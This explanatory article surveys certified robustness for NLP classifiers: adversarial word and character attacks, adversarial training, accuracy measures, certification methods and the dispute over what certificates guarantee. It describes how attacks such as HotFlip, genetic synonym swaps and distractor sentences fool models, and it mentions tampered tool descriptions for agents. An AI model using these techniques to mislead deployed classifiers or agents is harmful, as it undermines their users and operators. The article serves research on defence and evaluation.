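# Certified robustness in natural language processing: the guarantees, their cost in accuracy, and how robustness is measured

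## What adversarial text is and how robustness is defined

Researchers in certified robustness look for proofs that small changes to a machine learning model's input cannot change its output. In natural language processing (NLP), the input is text, and the model is most often a classifier, which gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review.

Neural networks compute with numbers, so a classifier first looks up a word vector for each word, which is a list of often 300 numbers. Words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) builds several such classifiers for film reviews. The simplest averages the vectors of all the words in a review and passes the average through a small network, which produces a single score whose sign decides the label.

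One of their classifiers correctly labelled a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative. When "discovered" replaced "found", the label became positive. The reviewer's opinion is the same in both versions, but the network received a different list of numbers at one position, which moved the score past the threshold for a positive label.

An adversarial example is an input altered in this way, so that a model gets it wrong even though the right answer has not changed. The classifiers in these early experiments were small, but scale alone has not removed the problem. When *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put random typos into one word in ten, with no attacker choosing them, GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% (from 90.5% to 75.8% in its thinking mode). *Brittlebench*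 (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that edits which preserve meaning lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 about as much as that of smaller open models.

Much of the early work on adversarial examples concerned images. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that changing all the pixels of an image by amounts too small to see could make a network classify it differently. In text, a reader can see every swapped word, and one swap ("good" to "bad") can reverse the meaning, so anyone who presents an adversarial text has to show that the correct answer has not changed.

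Researchers usually test whether altered text keeps its original label by asking people to classify it. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) gave 100 altered film reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original label. Because people also mislabel some unaltered texts, comparing their accuracy on original and altered versions is more informative than a single figure. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) found that crowd workers had a median accuracy of 87.49% on original news items and 85.71% on versions with altered letters.

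### Attacks on characters, words and sentences

An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks by the unit of text they change.

HotFlip changed characters to mislead a news classifier that reads text letter by letter. The classifier labelled a sentence about the centenary of Soweto, a South African township, as world news with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of "mood" in that sentence to a capital P made the classifier label it as science and technology with 95% confidence.

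The attack of Alzantot and colleagues replaces words in a review to make a sentiment classifier mislabel it. It picks a word and lists its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors that keeps synonyms close and antonyms apart. It then discards the neighbours that fit the context badly and chooses whichever remaining word most raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. A genetic algorithm repeats this over a population of 60 altered reviews, combining the most effective ones for up to 20 rounds. The attack fooled the classifier on 97% of the reviews tried and changed 14.7% of the words on average.

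That success rate depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to words, they required each replacement to be closely similar to the original word and the same part of speech, and they left function words alone. One or two swaps per sentence could fool their classifier on only 2% of the sentences it had labelled correctly. They also used a different classifier and sentences much shorter than film reviews, so the strict rules may not explain the whole gap.

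Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added whole sentences to Wikipedia paragraphs that systems had to answer questions about. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the system correctly answered John Elway. When a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added to the end of the paragraph, the system answered Jeff Dean instead. Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. The system missed a difference that mattered, which is nearly the reverse of the "discovered" case, where a harmless change altered the classifier's prediction.

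*RTD-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks, treats word swaps as the main practical threat. It argues that spell-checkers often catch typos, and that rewritten sentences often either fail to fool the model or drift from the original meaning. The point about typos is weaker for large language models, since Zhu and colleagues found that spell-checking did not reliably restore the accuracy lost to typos.

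Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's internal weights and can compute gradients, which give the rate at which the model's loss (a measure of its error) changes with each input number. HotFlip uses these gradients to estimate how much replacing character *a* with character *b* would raise the loss, by subtracting the gradient for *a* from the gradient for *b*. One forward and one backward run of the network are enough to rank every possible single swap in a text, whereas testing the swaps directly would take a separate run for each. The ranking is approximate, so it can miss a swap that works.

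A black-box attacker can only submit texts and read the outputs. The genetic attack on film reviews is of this type, although it needs the model's confidence in each label as well as the label itself. It was still effective with this limited access. But black-box attacks vary greatly, and one that tried random character changes did far less damage to the HotFlip news classifier than the gradient-guided search.

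### Data augmentation and adversarial training

Two defences became standard, and both change the training data. They are empirical defences, meaning researchers judge them by how well they resist known attacks and have no proof that they work against others.

In data augmentation, the developer adds randomly altered copies of the training texts, with their original labels. Jia and colleagues added four copies per review. The method takes little computation, but the number of possible variants multiplies with every word that can change, so a few random copies cover almost none of them.

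Adversarial training replaces the random copies with damaging ones. At each step an attack looks for the altered text on which the current model does worst, and the model then trains on that text. Written as a formula, the aim is to choose weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell_\theta(x', y)\right]$$

Here *x* is a text, *y* its correct label, *ℓ* the loss and *B(x)* the set of permitted variants of *x*. In practice, the largest loss the attack finds approximates the inner maximum.

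Early results of adversarial training on text were mixed. In the HotFlip experiments, it cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%, while training on random character changes only cut it to 96%. The attack still succeeded 69% of the time because training used a fast version of it, while the test used a slower and stronger search. Alzantot and colleagues saw no benefit. They generated 1,000 adversarial reviews, added them to the 25,000 reviews in the training set and trained a new model. It classified those 1,000 almost perfectly but was as easy to fool as before on the test set. This was a weak test of adversarial training, because the adversarial reviews stayed fixed while the model changed and were only a small part of the training set.

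Words don't vary smoothly as pixels do, so searching for the worst variant of a text is slow, and the search has to be repeated at every training step. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, describe the common workaround, which is to perturb the word vectors instead of the words. This is fast, but a perturbed vector may not correspond to any real word, and they link the limited success of these methods to that mismatch.

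More computing power has not closed the gap so far. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked spam filters and other classifiers built on language models of up to about 14 billion parameters. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing budgets, the attacker gained at every model size. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and the paper leaves open the possibility that it might eventually reverse.

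### Four measures of accuracy

A classifier's robustness is measured against a perturbation set, written *B(x)* in the formula above, which contains the input and every altered version of it that an attacker is assumed to be able to use. Researchers choose this set, and their choice is open to argument. A certificate is a proof that the model's prediction on one input is the same across the whole set. Four measures of robustness follow.

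- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly.
- Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every alteration in the perturbation set.
- Accuracy under attack is its accuracy on the alterations that a particular attack finds.
- Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that also have a certificate.

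Instead of accuracy under attack, many papers report an attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. In Wang and Lin's benchmark, the language model BERT labelled 91.54% of film-review sentences correctly, but 6.59% after TextFooler, an attack that swaps in synonyms, altered them. The success rate was therefore (91.54 − 6.59) / 91.54, or about 93%. Against TextBugger, which combines character changes with word swaps, BERT's accuracy was 28.08%. Accuracy under attack depends on both the model and the attack, and these two attacks use different perturbation sets.

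Robust accuracy is the quantity of interest, and for most texts nobody can compute it. The last two measures enclose it. Take a correctly classified input with a certificate. The proof covers every member of *B(x)*, so the input counts towards robust accuracy. Now take any input that counts towards robust accuracy. Whichever variant an attack returns from *B(x)*, the model classifies it correctly, so the input also counts towards accuracy under attack. Hence:

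certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The right-hand inequality holds only if the attack stays inside the perturbation set. If the set allows one typo per sentence and the attack makes three, the attack may break inputs that are robust to one typo, and accuracy under attack can fall below robust accuracy. Jia and colleagues faced a version of this problem. The original genetic attack checked each swap against the already altered text, so one swap could permit or forbid others, and the set of reachable texts was hard to determine. They redefined the permitted swaps relative to the original review, so that the attack and the proof used the same set.

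Either bound can be far from the true robust accuracy. A weak attack leaves accuracy under attack much too high. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) re-tested an image defence that had kept 75% accuracy under its original evaluation, and a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be incorrect. A crude proof method leaves certified accuracy too low, because an input without a certificate may still be robust.

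### One sentence with 2,951 variants

When a text is short and few edits are allowed, researchers can check every variant and compare the bounds with the exact results. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, used the sentence "you 've seen them a million times .", which their classifier correctly labelled negative. They allowed up to three typos, each replacing a letter with one fixed neighbour on the keyboard. The sentence has 26 letters, which gives 26 variants with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, or 2,951 in all.

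One way to test the classifier is to run a single attack, such as HotFlip. HotFlip searched these variants and found none that changed the label, so the sentence counts as correct when measuring accuracy under attack.

Checking all 2,951 variants, however, shows that the classifier is not robust on this sentence. The label becomes positive when one letter changes and "seen" becomes "sern".

The remaining option is to prove a bound. For each label, Huang and colleagues compute a range guaranteed to contain its score on every variant, using two runs of the network instead of 2,951. If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest, a sentence is certified. No sound method could certify the sentence here, because "sern" is a counterexample. When the ranges overlap, though, we can't tell from the calculation alone whether a counterexample exists or the ranges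 are simply too wide.

Over the whole test set of film-review sentences, again with up to three typos, the results in per cent were:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Robust accuracy (every variant checked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Data augmentation | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Training to make the bound provable | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

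The adversarially trained model appeared the most robust of the four under attack, but about two thirds of that apparent robustness disappeared when every variant was checked. It had been trained against the same attack used to test it. The gap was much smaller for synonym swaps on the same dataset, with accuracy of 76.8% under attack and 74.6% when every variant was checked. Sentences had at most 5,136 variants with synonym swaps, compared with up to 1,436,026 with three typos.

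Full film reviews have too many variants to check this way. The median review has 10^31 under the word swaps that Jia and colleagues allowed, so robust accuracy can only be bounded from above and below. One of their classifiers, trained to make the bound provable, had 75.0% accuracy under the genetic attack and 74.2% certified accuracy on 1,000 reviews, so its robust accuracy on them is known to within a percentage point. The same design trained with data augmentation had 35.2% accuracy under attack and 0.3% certified accuracy, so its robust accuracy could lie anywhere between those figures.

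## How guarantees became a research aim, and the dispute over what they secure

Spam filters faced deliberately altered text long before neural networks did. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described how spammers beat early filters by adding innocent words to their emails and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. Whenever developers adjusted the filters to catch these tricks, spammers switched to others, and developers had to rebuild the filters by hand. The paper's aim was to automate part of that work.

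Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest between spammer and filter as a game. The filter adds up the evidence from each word. The spammer works out the cheapest changes that would get an email past the filter, and makes them if they cost less than a delivered email is worth. A second version of the filter then classifies emails on the assumption that the spammer follows exactly this strategy. In experiments it could greatly outperform an ordinary filter, but it was the best reply only to that predicted strategy, and a spammer who behaved differently might still get through. The calculation also assumed that each side knew the other's costs, which Dalvi and colleagues thought unlikely in practice.

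In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained a linear classifier for the case where its input lost the K features whose loss would hurt it most. In a spam filter, these features would be words. They were concerned with attackers, but also with features that disappear for other reasons. A word such as "hurricane" may be a good sign of spam in the training emails and then vanish from later ones, and pixels in a camera can die. Because they planned for the worst case, they didn't have to predict which features would go missing or model the cause.

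For a linear classifier, the worst case is easy to find. A linear spam filter, for example, gives each word a weight and marks an email as spam if the weights add up to more than zero. Suppose an email contains "free" (weight 4), "pills" (3), "order" (2), "today" (1) and "regards" (−2), for a total of 8. A spammer who may delete two words lowers the total most by deleting "free" and "pills". That leaves 1, so the filter still marks the email as spam whichever two words the spammer deletes. With three deletions the total can drop to −1, and the email gets through.

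In general, let $x_j$ be the features of a text, $w_j$ their weights and $y$ the correct label, written as +1 or −1. Each feature contributes $y w_j x_j$ to the score for the correct label. If $T_K$ is the set of the K features that contribute most, the lowest score that K deletions can produce is

$$\sum_j y\,w_j x_j \;-\; \sum_{j \in T_K} y\,w_j x_j$$

If this number is above zero, no choice of K deletions can change the label. An email of 200 different words can lose ten of them in about 2 × 10^16 ways, and a single subtraction checks them all. Globerson and Roweis chose the weights to keep the worst-case score high across the training data, which makes the classifier less likely to rely on a few words. They ran a synthetic test in which the most informative of 20 features was sometimes missing. As it went missing more often, a standard linear classifier made more errors, while theirs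 made about the same number throughout.

### From images to text

The subtraction works because each word's contribution is fixed. In a neural network, the effect of deleting one word depends on which other words remain, so the most damaging combination of deletions may not consist of the words that do the most damage individually. Finding the exact worst case is NP-complete for general networks (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, 2023), and exact methods have scaled poorly to modern network sizes.

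In 2018 several groups settled for a bound on the worst case and trained image classifiers to make that bound tight enough to prove robustness. Jia and colleagues credit Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, and Wong and Kolter, for methods based on convex optimisation, and Dvijotham, Gowal and their colleagues for interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lower and an upper bound for every number through the network. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published certificates based on randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote over many randomly altered copies of it. Images were the natural starting point because the range within which a pixel may vary is already an interval.

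In 2019, two papers at EMNLP, an NLP conference, brought certificates to neural text classifiers, and some of their co-authors had earlier worked on certificates for images. Raghunathan and Liang co-authored the paper by Jia and colleagues. Stanforth, Gowal, Dvijotham and Kohli, who had all worked on IBP for images, co-authored the paper by Huang and colleagues. Uesato, whose re-test had broken an image defence, also co-authored the IBP work on images.

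Huang and colleagues wrote that adversarial training and data augmentation might create a false sense of security, since a stronger attack could always appear. They proposed formal verification as an alternative to "continuing the race with adversaries", and believed theirs was the first paper to apply it to neural networks for text. Jia and colleagues also wanted a guarantee against every permitted alteration, but they had a second motive. They regarded robustness to synonym swaps as necessary, though not sufficient, for understanding language, because a model that understands a review should not change its prediction when words are replaced with synonyms.

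The 2019 proofs required working through each type of layer in a small network. A voting method introduced in 2020 could certify the much larger BERT. Goyal and colleagues say the method is appealing because it needs no knowledge of a network's structure and therefore works with any classifier.

Jia and colleagues had said they also wanted to handle inserted and deleted words. Certificates for edit distance, which allow insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, appeared in 2023, before *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field. More recent work concerns language models that act as agents. *CAGE* (2026), a paper on certificates for agents that use software tools, cites a 2025 method by Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh that gives a certified lower bound on how often an agent picks the right tool when an attacker has tampered with the tool descriptions.

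### How large the field became

Certification was a minority interest when Goyal and colleagues surveyed defences for text in 2022. Their summary tables list about 45 separate works on adversarial training, about 20 on detecting, correcting or restricting alterations, and 15 on certification, which is roughly one in five of the total. One of the 15 is about speech and another is about poisoned training data, which leaves 13 that certify text classifiers against altered inputs.

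These counts are a snapshot, so they don't show growth from year to year. But if Huang and colleagues were right about being first, almost all of the certification work on neural text models dates from the few years between their paper and the survey. Goyal and colleagues noted that researchers had tried these methods on few tasks and on smaller networks, and had not shown that the methods generalise across network types.

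Mangal and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that the number of papers on adversarial robustness, for all kinds of data, would pass 8,000 by 2024. But they described the practical impact of this research as unclear. Models remained vulnerable, companies deployed them anyway, and certified defences were "not widely adopted". Two years later, Cullen and colleagues still placed certification at "low levels of technology readiness". One obstacle they identify is that practitioners have no clear criteria for comparing certification schemes.

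Standards may not fill that gap soon. Cullen and colleagues refer to ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and to the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute. Both are general documents about how an organisation should handle risk, and neither specifies what certified accuracy a text classifier needs or which alterations the guarantee should cover.

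### The argument for certificates

Stated step by step, the case for certificates runs as follows.

1. Empirical defences tend to fail once someone finds a stronger attack.
2. A text usually has too many variants to test one by one.
3. A certificate covers every variant in the perturbation set.
4. So a certified model is more secure than an uncertified one.

Empirical defences have been broken repeatedly, which supports the claim that they tend to fail. Some may be sound, but nobody can tell which, because a defence that has survived every known attack could still fail against a stronger one.

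A long text can have too many variants to check one by one. Under the swaps that Jia and colleagues allow, one film review has 10^271 variants. Even a search that samples a tiny fraction of them is slow. For one of their classifiers, the genetic attack took over three hours on 1,000 reviews, while computing certificates for the same reviews took five seconds.

A certificate covers every variant by definition, provided that the proof is correct and the computer carries it out faithfully. Certificates from randomized smoothing, however, hold only with a stated probability, and Mangal and colleagues give 99.9% as the minimum for entry to a public leaderboard. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents a certifier that accounts for rounding, and measures the resulting loss in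 certified accuracy.

These premises do support using certified accuracy as a lower bound on robust accuracy. Mangal and colleagues prove that the bound holds across all the inputs a model might meet, provided the right answer stays the same throughout each perturbation set. This condition is hard to meet for text, though easy to meet for tiny changes to pixels.

Researchers, however, only measure certified accuracy on a sample of those inputs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, connects the measured figure to the true one. If a model is correct and certified on a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ randomly chosen texts, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true share $p$ satisfies

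$$p \;\ge\; \hat{p} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The best film-review classifier from Jia and colleagues had 74.2% certified accuracy on 1,000 random test reviews. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, which gives 95% confidence that its certified accuracy on reviews of this kind is at least 70.3%.

That figure comes from one trained model, and training the same design again may give a different result. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies between training runs with different random seeds by more than most published improvements. A seed that does better than average on one test set may not do so on another. A developer who trains many models and keeps the one with the best certified accuracy should therefore measure that model's certified accuracy again on fresh data.

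### Certified and wrong

The argument so far supports a lower bound on accuracy against a particular kind of attacker. The last step goes further, and Cullen and colleagues reject it in "Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security", which they presented as a talk at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in July 2025.

Their objection begins with the fact that a certificate makes no reference to the correct label. For a classifier *F* and a text *x*, it guarantees only that *F(x′) = F(x)* for every *x′* in the perturbation set. This gives a lower bound on the distance from *x* to the nearest point where the prediction changes, and that distance can be large even when the prediction is wrong.

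A classifier that ignored its input and labeled every review "positive" would have a certificate for every input, because no alteration could change its answer. Its certified radius (the largest number of edits for which a certificate holds) would be unlimited. A spam filter that let every email through would also be perfectly robust, but spammers could get past it without altering their messages.

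Researchers can answer part of this by measuring certified accuracy, which counts only correct predictions. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the constant classifier has a certificate for every review but a certified accuracy of only 50%. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* separates the two figures for this reason. The share of inputs with a certificate shows how cautious the proof method is, and the share that are also correct is the one that matters before deployment.

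This answer works for a test set, where the correct labels are known, but not for someone using the classifier afterwards, who sees a certified prediction and has no correct label to compare it with. Cullen and colleagues count this among the security risks of certification, since users may expect more from a "guaranteed" result than has been proved. A moderator who stops checking certified predictions would miss every wrong prediction that is certified as stable.

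Training for certificates can push a model some way towards the constant classifier. The training rewards outputs that change little when the input changes, and if the proof method is loose, they must be steadier than robustness requires. Mangal and colleagues, who favour certified training, acknowledge that it can over-regularise a model (hold its outputs so steady that it fits the data less well), which would damage both its accuracy and its true robustness.

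Robustness by itself proves little about whether a model understands its input, because the constant classifier in the thought experiment is robust and relies on no irrelevant features, yet understands nothing. Mangal and colleagues argue that adversarial examples reveal a reliance on features that no person would consider relevant, as when an imagined image classifier calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. They may well be right about models that fail the test.

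### When the attacker has already acted

In an experiment, the researcher has the original text and asks whether an attacker could change its label, but a deployed system receives text that someone may already have altered. Cullen and colleagues describe a "paradox of detection without distinction", in which a certificate can show how close an input is to the nearest change of label but not which side of that change it should be on.

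Suppose a filter correctly marks an email as spam. The spammer makes five edits, and the filter labels the new version legitimate, with a certified radius of three edits. The certificate is valid, because changing the new version by up to three edits would not change its label. But the original is five edits away, so the certificate does not cover it. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) showed that attackers can produce such misleading certificates deliberately, by making changes larger than the certified radius.

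Mangal and colleagues consider a system that computes a certificate for each incoming input and returns no answer when it can't find one. They prove that any input the system does answer is not an adversarial example.

The two positions are compatible because the theorem assumes that the attacker's changes are no larger than the certificate covers, and Cullen and colleagues do not. If the spammer could make only three edits, the original email would be within three edits of the version received. The certificate guarantees that the filter labels every email within that distance "legitimate", but the filter marked the original as spam. A spammer limited to three edits therefore could not have produced this result, though one allowed five could.

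The theorem also uses "not an adversarial example" in a narrow sense, to mean that the filter gives the input the same label it would have given the original. If the filter was wrong about the original, it is also wrong about the input.

Applying the proof to text raises a further problem, because it works backwards from the received version to the original and so needs a perturbation set that works in both directions. Edit distance does, since any five edits can be undone by five others. The word swaps of Jia and colleagues may not, because they draw each word's substitutes from its eight nearest neighbours, and a word can be among another's eight nearest without the reverse being true. The permitted swaps also depend on the original text, which the receiving system doesn't have. Their certificates are sound for their intended use, which starts from an unaltered review, but a certificate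 for a received review might not cover the one the attacker started from.

When a system declines to answer because it cannot certify an input, the missing certificate proves nothing about that input. Mangal and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit this by sending inputs that the system cannot certify. If a person has to read each one, the attacker can overwhelm the staff without changing any labels.

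### Whether the limited guarantee is worth having

Certificates still have some use. An attacker who needs five edits instead of three has to work harder, and the extra edits may spoil the message. Dalvi and colleagues likewise observed in 2004 that a spammer will not alter an email so much that it no longer sells the product. The protection a given radius offers therefore depends on how much an attacker can change the text before it stops serving the attacker's purpose, which a certificate does not measure.

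Mangal and colleagues defend robustness to small, formally defined changes as a minimum requirement. They focus on changes measured by ℓp distance, which is how far apart two lists of numbers are, such as the pixels of two images. Real attackers can make other changes too, but a model for critical uses should at least withstand these small ones. They also doubt that anyone can do better by certifying against all changes that preserve meaning, because nobody has a formal definition of "same meaning". A second neural network could judge whether two inputs are equivalent, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the proof worthless. The argument is about images, but it seems at least as strong for text.

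Adversarial training, like certification, offers no protection against wrong predictions on unaltered text, and its developers also test it against an assumed set of changes. The objections of Cullen and colleagues therefore count against calling a certified model secure, but much less against choosing it over a similarly accurate model with an empirical defence.

Accuracy, however, is often not similar. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, a classifier with ordinary training labelled 89% of unaltered reviews correctly, but only 7.9% under the genetic attack. The same design with certified training scored 81% and 75.0%. If attackers alter a share *q* of the reviews in this way, certified training gives the better overall accuracy when

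$$81(1-q) + 75.0q \;>\; 89(1-q) + 7.9q$$

which happens when *q* is above about 11%. With fewer attacks than that, the ordinary classifier makes fewer mistakes in total. An operator might still prefer the certified one, because errors that an attacker chooses tend to do more harm than errors that occur by chance. For a spam filter, where altered messages are routine, the sum could easily favour certification. For a program that sorts film reviews nobody has a reason to tamper with, it probably wouldn't.

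The critique by Cullen and colleagues, published two years after the paper by Mangal and colleagues, does not appear to have drawn a direct reply. Some later work addresses feasibility instead. Mangal and colleagues had placed their hopes in Lipschitz-based training, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. They saw scale as the main difficulty and noted that standard attention, the core mechanism of today's language models, has no such limit. *LipNeXt* (2026) extended Lipschitz-based certification to models with a billion parameters. Greater scale may make certified models more accurate and so more attractive to deploy, but their certificates will still guarantee only that a prediction is stable.

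## Which changes to a text a guarantee covers

A certificate holds only for the texts in its perturbation set, so anyone who relies on one needs to know which real alterations the set contains. Researchers have mostly used four kinds of set. The review "the acting was really dull" can illustrate how they differ.

Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace every word at once. For each position *i* of a text *x* they fix a list *S(x,i)* of permitted words, which includes the original word. The set is

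$$B_{\text{all}}(x) = \{x' : x'_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every } i\}$$

Suppose the lists allow "performance" for "acting", "truly" or "genuinely" for "really", and "boring" for "dull". The review then has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions, including the original, all with five words in the same order.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, add a limit *R* on how many words may change:

$$B_R(x) = \{x' \in B_{\text{all}}(x) : x' \text{ differs from } x \text{ in at most } R \text{ positions}\}$$

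The review has 5 versions with *R* = 1 and 10 with *R* = 2. The two definitions are the same when *R* equals the length of the text, as it did in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

Edit distance needs no synonym list. The set contains every text that at most *r* insertions, deletions and substitutions can produce:

$$B_r(x) = \{x' : d_{\text{edit}}(x, x') \le r\}$$

The edits may apply to characters or to whole words. If they apply to words and the attacker has a vocabulary of 50,000, allowing a single edit gives 549,996 possible versions of the review. One of them, "acting was really dull", keeps the review's meaning, but another, "the acting was really brilliant", reverses it.

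The fourth kind of set is a region around the word vectors, such as a box or a ball. It contains every vector close enough to the original, whether or not that vector corresponds to a word.

| Altered review | Every word, from lists | One word, from lists | One word-level edit | Box around the listed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the acting was truly dull | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| the acting was truly boring | yes | no | no | yes |
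| the acting was really brilliant | no | no | yes | only if its vector falls inside |
| the acting was not really dull | no | no | yes | no |
| really dull was the acting | no | no | no | no |

These sets contain free paraphrases only if *r* is very large. Adding a sentence to a paragraph, as in the attack that made a system answer "Jeff Dean", also takes many edits.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) treats substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion separately and measures the certified radius for each in a different unit. For deletion, the radius is the number of words deleted; for reordering, the total number of places that all the words move; and for insertion, a distance between word vectors. For substitution, it is the total of how far down its synonym list each replacement sits, so a radius of 200 on a 50-word text covers replacing every word with any of its four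 closest synonyms. A larger radius for one operation therefore doesn't necessarily mean a stronger guarantee than a smaller radius for another.

### How a synonym list is built

Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms because antonyms such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences and so have similar vectors. Like the genetic attack, Jia and colleagues use "counter-fitted" vectors, which separate antonyms. For each word they take the eight nearest neighbours and drop any beyond a fixed distance.

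A language model then checks whether each neighbour fits the sentence. It computes the probability of a stretch of text running from six words before the swap to six words after it. A substitute *w* stays on the list if

$$\log P(x_{i-6:i-1},\, w,\, x_{i+1:i+6}) \;\ge\; \log P(x_{i-6:i+6}) - 5$$

If the logarithms are natural, the filter allows a swap to make the stretch up to about 148 times less probable. It also checks each swap beside the original neighbouring words, so two swaps that pass separately may read badly together. In one review, the attack changed "creepy guy" to "terrifying buddy".

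The number of variants is the product of the lengths of the lists. A review with 33 words that each have eight substitutes has 9^33 variants, slightly more than the median of 10^31 for IMDB, the collection of film reviews that Jia and colleagues used. The maximum of 10^271 corresponds to 284 such words. Jia and colleagues used all the neighbours during training, without the language-model filter, so they trained the classifier against a larger set of variants than the one they later certified.

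Giving all synonyms the same vector would guarantee, without a proof, that swapping them could not affect the classifier, but it would also merge words that are not synonyms. If "good" shares a vector with a synonym, and that word shares one with its own synonym, the whole chain has to share it. When Jia and colleagues merged words this way, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary fell into a single class, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

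The same chains limit what certificates can achieve. A chain of reviews might begin with "a good film" and end with "a bad film", with each review one permitted swap from the next. A certificate for any review guarantees that the next one gets the same label, so if every review had a certificate, the first and last would get the same label. If a classifier labels those two differently, at least one review in the chain must therefore lack a certificate, however good the proof method is.

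Another 24,389 words in the vocabulary had no neighbours, so the attacker couldn't change them. Jia and colleagues noticed that the attacker couldn't change words outside the vocabulary either, and that a model could get a high certified accuracy by basing its predictions on them. They considered this an invalid way to be robust and deleted those words from the reviews. The words in the vocabulary without neighbours remained, and a classifier could still base its predictions on them.

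### Whether the variants keep their meaning

Jia and colleagues' examples show how loose the lists of allowed substitutions are, even after a language model has filtered them. In an enthusiastic review of a Jim Carrey film, the attack changed "beautiful" to "handsome", "incredible" to "unthinkable" and "till" to "unless". In a hostile review of a television show, it changed "badly written" to "desperately written".

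Several groups have asked people to judge such changes. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined the output of two synonym attacks, TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. The people they surveyed often found that the meaning had changed, and 38% of the alterations introduced grammatical errors. When Morris and colleagues tightened the attacks' similarity requirements to match the human judgements, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

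In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people rate individual word swaps from four attacks on BERT, then used the ratings to calculate how often a whole altered text would keep its meaning. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning. The figure is this high largely because the calculation treats a text as keeping its meaning only if every swap in it is acceptable. If people accept 80% of swaps, and the swaps are independent, a text with ten swaps keeps its meaning only about 11% of the time.

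Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined four common ways of generating substitutes. A large fraction of the substitutes were ungrammatical or changed the meaning, and the automatic checks that attacks rely on were poor at catching them. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about texts from published attacks. They concluded that the attacks would be impractical wherever a person reads the text, and that smaller studies had been too optimistic about the attacks.

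Zhang and colleagues got more lenient judgments from a language model. They used a 2023 version of ChatGPT to judge whether texts that TextFooler had altered, and that had fooled a classifier, were still similar in meaning to the originals. It rated 58% of news items, 78% of Amazon reviews and 85% of IMDB reviews as similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small changes are harder to detect in longer texts, so the higher figures for reviews may partly reflect missed changes. ChatGPT's judgments are weaker evidence than those of human readers.

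A certificate for a sentiment classifier requires only that the correct label stay the same, which is a much weaker condition than keeping the meaning. "Desperately written" is not what the reviewer meant, but it is still a complaint. The volunteers in the study by Alzantot and colleagues usually gave altered reviews their original label, but they only had to say whether a review was positive or negative, so their answers don't conflict with the changes in meaning described above.

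The studies also looked at texts selected by attacks, which search for the variants that mislead the model most. A typical member of a perturbation set may be less strange, but that doesn't matter for a certificate, which has to cover the strangest members too.

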